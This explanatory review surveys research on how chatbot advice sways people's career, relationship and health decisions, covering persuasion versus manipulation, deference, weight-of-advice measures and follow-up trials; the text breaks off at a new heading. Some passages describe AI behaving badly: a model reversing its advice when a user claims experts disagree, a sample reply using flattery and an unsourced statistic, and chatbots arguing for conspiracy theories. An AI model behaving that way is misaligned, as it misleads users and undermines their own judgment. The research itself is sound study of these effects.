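# How AI reasoning persuades people about their own life choices, and what safeguards could limit unwanted influence

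## What does it mean to be persuaded by an AI about one's own life?

People ask chatbots for advice about their work, relationships, health, money and way of living. These decisions are life choices, which means the right answer depends partly on the chooser's own values and nobody can simply look it up. Chatbots usually give reasons for their advice, and the advice sometimes changes what people do. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study how strong this influence is, how it works and when it wrongs the person who asked.

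Suppose an employee has a secure job at an insurance company and an offer from a start-up. The start-up pays less but includes shares that may turn out to be worthless. The employee has eight months of savings and finds the present job dull. They describe all this to a chatbot and ask, "Should I quit?" The chatbot recommends taking the offer and gives several paragraphs of reasons. The employee had been leaning towards staying but is now undecided.

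### Where a chatbot's opinion comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict how a text continues. That text includes career columns, resignation stories and forum disputes about start-up shares, so the model learns arguments both for leaving a safe job and for staying.

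Further training turns a pre-trained model into something that gives advice. In a 2025 note on how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI said it fine-tunes the pre-trained model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. Part of this work is preference training, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate as better. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then sample answers from the LLM, score them with the reward model, and adjust the LLM towards answers that score highly.

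The reward model is only a proxy for what the developers want. This matters for the employee because a rating measures how good a reply looks to a rater, and nothing in that outline measures whether a person who resigned was glad of it two years later.

A model trained this way can argue either side. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, from public policy to everyday etiquette. The researchers first made each model pick a side several times and treated the pick as its position, which they stress is a pattern of behaviour and not a belief. They then asked for the best argument for each side in separate, fresh conversations. Two other LLMs scored how strongly each answer supported one side or the other, from -4 to +4. Half the difference between the paired scores shows how closely the answers follow the request, and their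 average shows how much the model's own position affects them. When the researchers asked for arguments, the first figure was 3.87 out of 4 and the second was close to zero. The employee could get a polished case for leaving and, in a new chat, an equally polished case for staying.

When users asked for advice on public policy, three of the six models mostly followed whichever side the user leaned toward, one pushed its own pick, and two reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. All six pushed their own picks more than four times harder on moral dilemmas than on policy. Every model could argue either side on request, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them. Users seldom learn any of this. When the question concerned the user's own decision, only 15% of replies presented a view as the model's own.

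An AI's ability to argue both sides fluently would matter little if people saw through the weaker case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. With a standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to about 4.6 points and left the fall almost intact, while a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Both restraints work because one side of a conspiracy theory is usually false. But there is an honest case for both the start-up and the insurance company, so a rule to tell the truth does not settle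 which case the employee hears.

The employee's own wording can also change the reply. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and stated the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. Across seven models, the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Most often, the model was uncertain when given the chance of success and advised against when given the chance of failure. So an employee who writes that the start-up has a 40% chance of surviving might be told that it depends, while one who writes that it has a 60% chance of not surviving might be told "no".

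*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) tested models that developers have since replaced. Asked "Should I quit my job to protect my health?", one model answered that it needed more information and gave a sensible explanation. When the user then claimed that most experts gave a different answer, the model switched to a plain yes, again with a sensible explanation.

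### Reasons, tricks and authority

All of this can happen without anyone wanting the employee to resign. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), count it as AI persuasion whenever an AI system changes what its users believe. They deliberately leave intent out of the definition because a system can persuade people of things its designers never intended.

That definition covers both good arguments and unfair tactics, so *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion convinces people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation convinces them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Both include strengthening a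 view the person already holds, as well as changing it.

Two details of their account fit life choices well. Rational persuasion can draw on feelings, so the employee's boredom is a legitimate reason to weigh. The listener must also be able to follow the argument, so a page of share-option jargon that the employee cannot understand is not rational persuasion, even if it is accurate.

Both definitions describe the message. Deference describes what the listener does with it: adopting a view because of who or what stated it, and not because one has judged the reasons. Suppose the chatbot's reply to the employee contained this passage:

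> The start-up has money for eighteen months and you have savings for eight, so you would have time to find something else if it failed. Nine in ten people who make this move say they would do it again. Someone with your drive will regret staying. I would take the offer.

The opening sentence is rational persuasion if the figures are right, because the employee can check them and see why they matter. If the "nine in ten" figure has no source, that sentence misrepresents the evidence and is manipulation. The remark about drive and regret combines flattery with fear of a loss, and El-Sayed and colleagues include both in their list of mechanisms. The last sentence gives a verdict without a reason. An employee who follows it because they think the AI has read everything is deferring to the AI.

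These categories can be hard to tell apart. If a good survey had really found nine in ten, the same sentence would be rational persuasion, and the employee could not tell the difference from the screen. The employee might also accept the arithmetic in the opening sentence without reading it, which would be deference. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

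One way to tell deference from conviction is to ask what would reverse the change of mind. An employee convinced by the eighteen months of funding should reconsider on learning that the money will run out in four. An employee who deferred to the chatbot has no particular reason to reconsider unless they come to trust it less. Deferring is often sensible, as with a doctor's reading of a scan, but it is harder to defend on a question that depends on one's own values. A change of mind after a well-argued reply also doesn't prove that the arguments caused it. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), advice on a moral dilemma influenced people as much without reasons as with them.

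People treat a recommendation and the reasons for it as separate. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they picked one that shared their reasons but recommended the other option, in 31% one that agreed with them on both, and in 29% one that shared only their decision. This preference suggests that people want some disagreement, at least when choosing whom to ask.

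### How researchers measure the pull of advice

Psychologists had a method for measuring influence long before chatbots. In the judge-advisor set-up, a participant gives a numerical estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise. The measure is the weight of advice, meaning how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final opinion - first opinion) / (advice - first opinion)

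Say the employee starts out 30% inclined to quit, reads advice equivalent to 80%, and ends at 50%. The employee has moved 20 of the 50 points between the starting view and the advice, so the weight is 20/50, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it fully.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, gathered before today's chatbots. People typically move about 30% of the way from their own opinion toward the adviser's, although meeting in the middle would usually give a more accurate estimate when the two opinions are independent and the advice is well meant. The standard explanation is that people weigh their own judgment more heavily than anyone else's. They gave advice more weight when the adviser appeared better, moving 32% of the way for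 advisers described in ways that suggested poor advice, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for flattering ones. This is not irrational, because a good reputation is some evidence of good advice, but it leaves room for deference.

For forecasts, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports similar average weights for advice from a personal AI (0.41) and from a human expert (0.44). The employee's weight of 0.4 would be unremarkable.

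These figures are unstable when the advice lies close to the first opinion, because the formula then divides by a very small number. The forecasting study therefore dropped rounds with a gap below five units and cut off weights outside the range from 0 to 1. A different estimate of the personal AI's influence, from the same kind of round, was 0.55. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) points out that averages can also mislead. A group average of 0.4 may mean that everybody moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it completely and six ignored it.

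The formula is harder to apply to life choices. Someone has to convert several paragraphs of prose into a number such as 80%. If an employee was already 80% inclined to quit and the reply is also scored at 80%, the gap is zero and the formula is undefined, even if the reply moved the employee from thinking about quitting to resigning. Small shifts can also matter more than large ones. An employee who moves from 30% to 50% may stay in the job, while one who moves from 45% to 55% could resign. The weight is also 0.4 whether the employee was convinced, was tricked or deferred.

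Asking people how convincing they found advice does not establish whether it changed their decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot or another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

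### Why life choices are harder to study than facts

If people ask an AI for the distance between two cities, an experimenter can check whether the advice brought them closer to the truth and call it over-reliance when they followed a wrong answer. For "Should I quit?", the experimenter has no known correct answer to check against. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) says the answer to such questions depends on the user's values, on changing circumstances and on information that is never complete. Two employees with identical offers could rightly decide differently, so a researcher who sees one of them follow the chatbot cannot tell from that alone whether relying on it was a mistake.

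Much of the relevant information is also private. The employee may not have mentioned a sick parent or a shaky marriage, and a researcher who later reads the conversation won't know about them either. A friend would probably ask, but Cheng and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that LLMs tend to fill in what is missing and commit to an answer. Models vary in how many questions they ask. In 2025 tests by Cahyono and Subramanian, GPT-4o asked none in 42% of its replies, while o4-mini asked six or more in about half.

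The results of a career choice can also take years to appear. The start-up may fail in its third year, or the insurer may cut the employee's old department in the second. Records of private chats are scarce, and they rarely show whether the user followed the advice, let alone how it turned out. Even a researcher who tracked the employee for a decade could not observe how the other career would have gone.

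Experiments can partly avoid this problem by comparing pieces of advice with each other instead of with a correct answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a performance bonus that gave them some stake in the result. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choices. The recommendations came from two different models given identical product information, and one was aggressive while the other was conservative. About 37% of the difference between them carried over into people's final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation took on more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk, so neither group chose better by that measure.

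## How many people ask AI about life choices, and how many act on the answer?

The pension experiment measured how strongly advice influenced recruited participants. Outside such experiments, the effect of AI advice depends on how many people ask for it and how many act on it.

Users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. Kashmir Hill reported the figures on 29 November 2026 in "A.I. Is His Wingman", which Faisal (2026) summarises in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. OpenAI did not release the document, so outsiders cannot check how its researchers defined life advice or chose the conversations.

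### Why the estimates differ so much

An earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), found a far lower share of personal topics among more than 1.1 million conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites its results as 28.8% practical guidance, 24.4% seeking information, 23.9% writing, and only 1.9% relationships or personal reflection. If nearly half of OpenAI's 15% is interpersonal, about 7% of conversations are, more than three times the earlier figure.

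Growth may explain some of the gap, but the 1.9% is a share of messages and the 15% is a share of conversations. If someone sends thirty messages about a spreadsheet in one conversation and three about a break-up in another, the break-up accounts for half of their conversations but only 9% of their messages. The categories may also differ, so the employee's question about leaving the insurance company could count as practical guidance in one scheme and as life advice in the other.

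Surveys count people instead, and their figures are higher still. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) concludes from consumer surveys and usage data that up to 20% of LLM users regularly ask for personal advice. In a July 2026 poll for the price-comparison company Uswitch, 837 of 2,000 UK adults (42%) had turned to AI for advice (*Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice*, 2026). That figure covers advice of any kind, and the source is a press release. Of the 837, 23% said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. A quarter of those reported a financial loss, and about a fifth reported a damaged relationship.

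Many people can seek personal advice from AI even if few messages are about it. For example, someone who asks about a divorce once and about work every day has sought personal advice, but almost all of their messages are about work. Florence Enock, lead author of the survey behind the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, says most respondents use chatbots for practical tasks and many also turn to them for personal advice. Among the 625 active ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues studied, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use.

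### Asking for a verdict or for help in deciding

"Life advice" also covers very different requests. Kyle, a hedge-fund worker in Manhattan and the main figure in Hill's story, has chatbots polish a dating profile and explain what messages from dates mean. The first task is improving something he has already written, while the second requires the chatbot to judge what another person was thinking.

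Cheng and colleagues built a typology around this difference. Oracle use means asking an AI to supply a judgment or decision on a personal question, instead of material for making one's own. The typology covers four kinds of task and gives each an oracle role and a non-oracle role. The employee with the start-up offer could ask for either:

| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
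| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does my manager's silence mean they want me gone?" | Contextualizer: "What could my manager's silence mean?" |
| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Would it be disloyal to leave now?" | Deliberator: "Why might people disagree about whether leaving now is disloyal?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I quit?" | Strategist: "What options do I have besides quitting and staying?" |
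| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a message telling my partner I want the new job." | Editor: "Here is my message to my partner. Make it warmer." |

The labels describe the user's request, regardless of the chatbot's reply. Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit requests, so the figures exclude an employee who only writes that they are miserable at work. They had an LLM sort the messages into the eight roles or "not applicable". On a test sample, it agreed with one human annotator 72% of the time and with the other 74%. That is reasonable agreement for nine labels, but it leaves room for error.

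They applied the typology to two public collections of conversations. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, holds conversations between 1,058 people and more recent models. When people asked what something meant or whether it was right, more than 90% of their requests in both collections were oracle requests. But when they asked what to do, only 44% of requests in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace sought a decision, and the rest sought options or likely consequences. In ThoughtTrace, oracle requests were more common among men, people aged 34 or under and people who used AI at least weekly.

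The share of oracle requests in WildChat did not change significantly over its fourteen months, whether Cheng and colleagues measured it against personal questions or against all prompts in their sample. Among oracle requests, the share seeking interpretations rose and the share seeking options fell. But the collection ends in May 2024 and over-represents heavy users, so it is weak evidence about what people do now.

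Cheng and colleagues recruited 52 Americans who uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, a total of 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within the same person, the ratio of oracle to non-oracle requests among personal questions grew by a factor of 1.40 a year. If half of someone's personal questions were oracle requests, that share would be about 58% a year later. Requests for interpretations rose fastest, requests for decisions also rose, and requests for options fell.

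The increase is much less clear as a share of all prompts. By that measure, oracle requests stayed roughly flat, partly because donors asked for less ghost-writing. Without the writing roles, the odds rose 1.30-fold a year. Each donor's total number of messages doubled every year, while the number of oracle requests grew about 2.3-fold. So the donors asked for many more verdicts over time, mainly because they were using chatbots more for everything.

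These donors were not typical users. To qualify, they had to have had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot and to use one regularly for personal matters. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished the study. The data also cannot separate a change in the donors from a change in the models they used.

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent type of request. Asking for a decision ranked third in the group's self-reports but first in their actual messages. Surveys that rely on self-reports may therefore understate how often people ask AI for a decision.

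### What happened when researchers followed people up

None of this usage data shows whether people acted on the answers. The largest attempt to find out is a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

In the first version, from November 2025, 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants first picked health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed their chosen topic, each with a chatbot given a different combination of instructions. The instructions either stressed safety or did not, called for concrete steps or general advice, and included or left out the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked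 about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

The researchers have since enlarged the trial to 6,474 participants and added two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the version dated 26 August 2026, gives the main results, which are close to the earlier ones:

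| | First version (2025) | Enlarged version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed personal advice | 75.6% | 75–79%, depending on the group |
| Followed advice from the hobby chat | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Health topics | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Relationship topics | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Career topics | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| Problems rated very severe | 62% | 64% |
| Advice rated high-stakes or above | over 60% | over 65% |

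All three topic rates are lower than the overall rate, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had calculated them all over the same people. The topic rates are therefore best compared only with each other. Career advice came last both times, possibly because people can start walking every morning within three weeks, but changing jobs usually takes longer.

The 75.6% overstates the share of people whom the AI moved, because 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although the researchers had not asked that group to discuss a personal problem. The difference is 16.1 percentage points. About 60 of every 100 people who discussed a personal problem would have reported following the advice even if they had chatted about hobbies instead. In the enlarged trial the gap is wider, ranging from 19.6 points (75 - 55.4) in the group with the lowest uptake to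 23.6 points (79 - 55.4) in the group with the highest.

The 16-point difference does not measure the share of people whose choices the AI changed, because no group thought over the same health, job or relationship problems alone or with a friend. The hobby group shows only how readily people say they took up a chatbot's suggestion on a lighter subject. If the employee was already going to update their CV and the chatbot told them to, they still count as having followed the advice, so the true effect could be smaller than 16 points. It could also be larger if advice about hobbies is easier to follow.

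The question participants answered was also broad. A chatbot can make a dozen suggestions in 20 minutes, and people were more likely to report following advice after conversations dense with suggestions. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner might be told to keep a diary, talk to a friend and consider a trial separation. If they only keep the diary, they can truthfully say they followed the advice.

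Giving the chatbot personal details about participants made them slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7%, up from 73.6%). This was the only one of the three instructions that had a reliable effect. Participants were no more likely to follow a chatbot told to give concrete steps than one told to give general advice.

### How serious the choices were

Luettgau and colleagues worried that participants might be following only trivial advice. They had an LLM rate the advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take, then combined the ratings into a single measure of stakes. In the first version, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. In the enlarged trial, people were slightly less likely to follow advice about more important problems, but more than 60% still did.

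The researchers see this as a sign that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, but the data do not support so strong a conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that participants mostly raised relatively low-stakes issues, and in the first version they left seven people with "very high" stakes off their graph because the groups were too small for reliable averages. "High" stakes were therefore high only relative to the other issues in the trial. The trial included too few decisions as serious as a resignation or a divorce to show whether people follow a chatbot's advice on them as readily as its advice on a new bedtime.

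The researchers also filtered the chatbot's replies before participants saw them, using a second model they had trained on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. In the enlarged trial, 0.33% of the original replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 73 participants (1.13%) would have seen at least one. Ordinary chatbots do not have this filter, so the trial cannot show that following their advice is safe.

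Following the advice did not lastingly improve people's well-being. The first version's abstract said that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", meaning that right after the conversation, the advice groups had lower well-being than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. In the enlarged trial, well-being rose briefly in both the advice groups and the hobby group, but had returned to its starting level by the follow-up. The advice groups had no lasting advantage with any of the three models.

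In the first version, participants who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not. The same was true in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice probably doesn't explain the difference. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later.

### Following advice without being changed by it

All the uptake figures are self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues note that participants may misremember, or may give the answer they think the researchers want. Comparing them with the hobby group helps, because its members had the same reasons to say yes, but only if the pressure to say yes was equally strong in both groups. Someone who has confided a health problem to a chatbot might be more embarrassed to admit doing nothing about it than someone who ignored a tip about a hobby.

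Maier and colleagues avoided the problem by observing a decision directly. In their donation experiment, participants decided in advance how much of a £97 lottery prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. The chatbot was GPT-5.5, and the final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

Participants found the chatbot's advice much more convincing than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Yet participants pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

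One explanation for the equal donations is that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same thing. When they named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues think that in conversation it accommodated the user's own view. If so, the equal donations show that similar recommendations have similar effects from either source, but not how much people would have donated if the chatbot had argued for the full £97.

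That explanation does not account for the group without advice, which also gave about the same amount. But a chatbot that raised one person's donation by £20 and lowered another's by £20 would have influenced both without changing the average. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few pounds. Still, a strong push in one direction from AI advice should have shown up. Participants' first preferences also predicted their final donations very well.

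The results of the two studies can both be true, because people can follow advice without being changed by it. Suppose 100 employees ask a chatbot whether to quit. The chatbot recommends what 80 of them already favoured, and 70 of those go ahead. It recommends against what the other 20 favoured, and six of those switch. Seventy-six people have followed the advice, as in the UK trial, but only six have reversed their decision. The chatbot may also have influenced some of the 70 by giving them the confidence to do what they would otherwise have put off, but we couldn't detect this by counting how many people followed the advice.

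The number of UK participants who were like the 70 is unknown. The UK participants' stated intention to follow the advice, measured right after the chat, strongly predicted what they later reported, which fits the idea that many received advice they already liked. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain if participants were merely carrying out existing plans.

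In both the UK trial and the donation experiment, each paid volunteer had a single conversation and had not come with a pressing question. Real users choose when to ask and can return to the same question for months, as Kyle did. They may care more about the answer than volunteers do, or they may ask five times and act on none of the replies. Multiplying OpenAI's 15% by the trial's 75% gives about one conversation in nine, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often people act on the advice.

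A trial by Soh and colleagues, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), comes closer to the missing comparison between asking an AI and thinking alone. Over ten days, participants did the same four career-reflection activities either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or in a plain journaling interface. The researchers ran the trial with students and then with a larger online sample, and the people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The researchers used questionnaires about career identity, so the result concerns how firmly people held their plans, not whether they changed jobs. Weaker commitment is not necessarily a bad outcome, since some of those plans may have been worth reconsidering.

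## Is it the AI's reasoning that changes people's minds?

The employee with the start-up offer became undecided after reading the chatbot's reply. The comparison between eighteen months of funding and eight months of savings may have changed their mind, or the closing recommendation alone, "I would take the offer", may have done so. Researchers can find out by giving some people the whole reply and others only the recommendation.

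### Four explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that people weigh the AI's reasons. The employee compares the two figures and concludes that the move is less risky than it seemed.

Another possibility is that people treat fluent reasons as a sign of competence. The employee skims the reply, sees that it is orderly and full of figures, and infers that the chatbot knows about start-ups. Different paragraphs would have been just as persuasive if they were equally polished.

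People can defer to an AI even if it gives no reasons. An employee who thinks an AI is objective can accept its view the way they accept a weather forecast.

Finally, people may want relief from a hard decision. The employee has spent weeks going back and forth, and a recommendation from almost anyone would end that. It would also give them something to blame if the start-up failed.

Psychologists often sort such explanations with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the central route, where strong arguments persuade them but weak ones do not. People who are tired, distracted or indifferent take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's reputation. Weighing the reasons is part of the central route, while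 inferring competence from fluency and deferring to a source are part of the peripheral one. The wish for relief is a motive rather than a cue, but it gives people a reason to stop thinking early, which should make surface cues more persuasive.

People can be persuaded by an argument and by their trust in whoever makes it at the same time. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a friend who talks you out of buying a downhill mountain bike by reminding you that your commute is five flat, paved miles. You might change your mind partly because you see the point and partly because you trust the friend.

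Cognitive scientists use the term epistemic vigilance for how people check what others tell them. People check the source (is this adviser competent and honest?) and the content (does this fit what I already know?). Checking for faults takes much less effort than weighing an argument. The employee can notice that a reply gets their salary wrong without working out whether the shares are worth the risk.

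If researchers keep the recommendation and change what surrounds it, the four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Remove the reasons | Give absurd reasons instead | Present the AI as a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh the reasons | Less influence | No influence | No change |
| Fluent reasons suggest competence | Less influence | Less influence, if people notice | Little change |
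| People defer to the source | No change | No change, unless the source loses credibility | Changes if people trust one source more |
| People want relief | No change | No change, unless the advice becomes too silly to use | No change |

### Advice with and without an argument

Krügel and colleagues compared advice with and without reasons, using a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a stranger into its path, and the 1,269 participants had to judge whether pushing was right. The researchers independently varied whether the advice was for or against pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. This 2×2×2 design produced eight groups of about 160 people.

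Adding an argument to the advice made no reliable difference to whether people agreed with it. Among people whom ChatGPT advised to push, 70% agreed in one group and 77% in the other, and the groups differed only in whether they saw an argument. With groups of this size, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. An argument also made no difference when the advice was attributed to a human, so the result does not depend on special trust in machines.

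Krügel and colleagues therefore favour the relief explanation. In *Justification optional*, the version they published in 2026, they suggest that advice might give people an easy way to escape a moral dilemma. But they reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, and people reading about an imaginary trolley are under little pressure that advice could relieve.

The trolley problem is also a weak test of whether reasons matter. The argument for pushing is that several deaths are worse than one, which anyone who has read the scenario already knows. Participants who were told only to push may have weighed the same reason as those who saw it written out. The advice also came from an early version of ChatGPT, which wrote it in December 2022, within weeks of its release. We can infer little from that model's short justification about the longer, better-tailored arguments of current models.

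We can't settle the question by asking people what changed their minds. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, a news summary of an earlier experiment by the same team, reports that 80% of participants denied that ChatGPT's statements had influenced their answers, even though their answers had shifted towards those statements.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett used dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice favouring the selfish option and four favouring the generous one.

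In their first study, 189 people in the UK judged six such dilemmas after reading advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice. The AI persuaded people about as much as the philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy only when the advice was generous.

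The second study tested whether an AI's track record matters. The 490 participants judged a dilemma, talked to a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had instructed AdviceAI to give half of them useless answers. For example, when asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from -50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version at -33 and the good version at 38.

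Everyone then read the same sensible advice about the dilemma, and AdviceAI's earlier performance made no reliable difference to how much they changed their minds. This result is hard to explain if people defer to sources that have earned their trust. After the sensible advice, the average rating of the useless version had recovered to about zero, so participants seem to have judged the chatbot largely on its latest answer.

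The third study removed the reasons. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and then read advice to choose the selfish option, in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons:** the sensible advice from the earlier studies.
- **No reasons:** a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma so that the length matched.
- **Absurd reasons:** for example, that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

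Participants moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option when given no reasons, and 6.9 points away from it when given absurd reasons. Giving good reasons had no detectable advantage over giving no reasons.

The study detected no advantage from giving good reasons, but it was too small to rule one out. Across the good-reasons and no-reasons groups together, the average answer moved by 8.4 points. Since the groups were almost equal in size, this implies a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. The three-point gap could be chance, but the study can't exclude a real benefit of several points, which would be a large share of such a small effect.

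Landes and colleagues conclude that people apply a rule of "this advice seems good enough", moving towards an option because the AI recommended it, provided that they see no red flags in the answer. This is a minimal form of epistemic vigilance, in which people check the content for obvious faults but do not weigh it. The best evidence for this view is that absurd reasons pushed people away from the recommended option, which shows that participants read the text and did not accept whatever the AI recommended. However, the researchers had not predicted this effect, so it needs replicating.

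Both groups may have weighed the same reason, whether or not the advice stated it. The only strong selfish reason in the laptop dilemma is the extra $100, and the version without reasons repeated both prices. Someone who reads "sell the laptop for more money" will think of the $100 without help. If so, the experiment shows only that stating an obvious reason has no added effect. A better test would use a decision whose strongest arguments do not occur to people unprompted.

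Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink. But most participants said the AI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change.

### Do people defer to AI in particular?

Most of the evidence shows that the same advice has equal or less influence when it is attributed to an AI rather than a human. This suggests that people don't follow chatbots because they think machines are objective, since advice attributed to an AI would then have more influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved their moral judgments towards the AI's advice.

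Some studies have found that people respond less favorably to advice and arguments they think an AI wrote. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT-written advice as less effective and less authentic when they knew its source, and they were less inclined to recommend following it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that people agreed less with moral justifications they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. However, participants formed those beliefs themselves, and people may be more likely to guess that an AI wrote an argument if they dislike it.

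Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't always make people trust it less or rate its answers lower. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people talk to an AI. They told about half of them that it was an AI, and the rest thought it was a person. The two groups trusted their conversation partner about equally, and those who knew it was an AI rated its answers slightly higher (5.78 against 5.46).

These comparisons rule out only extra deference to AI. People might defer equally to a chatbot and a philosopher, in which case the label would make no difference. Wolff's (2026) dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, comes closer to separating deference from the effect of the advice itself. Across its four studies, AI and human advice had similar effects. In one study, participants saw advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, the content of the advice and how helpful it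 seemed guided participants' choices more than its source did.

Wolff concludes that people use advice from either source to save effort. But in Wolff's first study, which used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, advice to stick to a moral rule changed people's choices, whereas advice to pursue the best overall outcome had little effect. If people only wanted someone else to decide for them, both kinds of advice should have worked. People seem more willing to use advice this way when they already find the recommended choice acceptable.

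### Where reasons do make a difference

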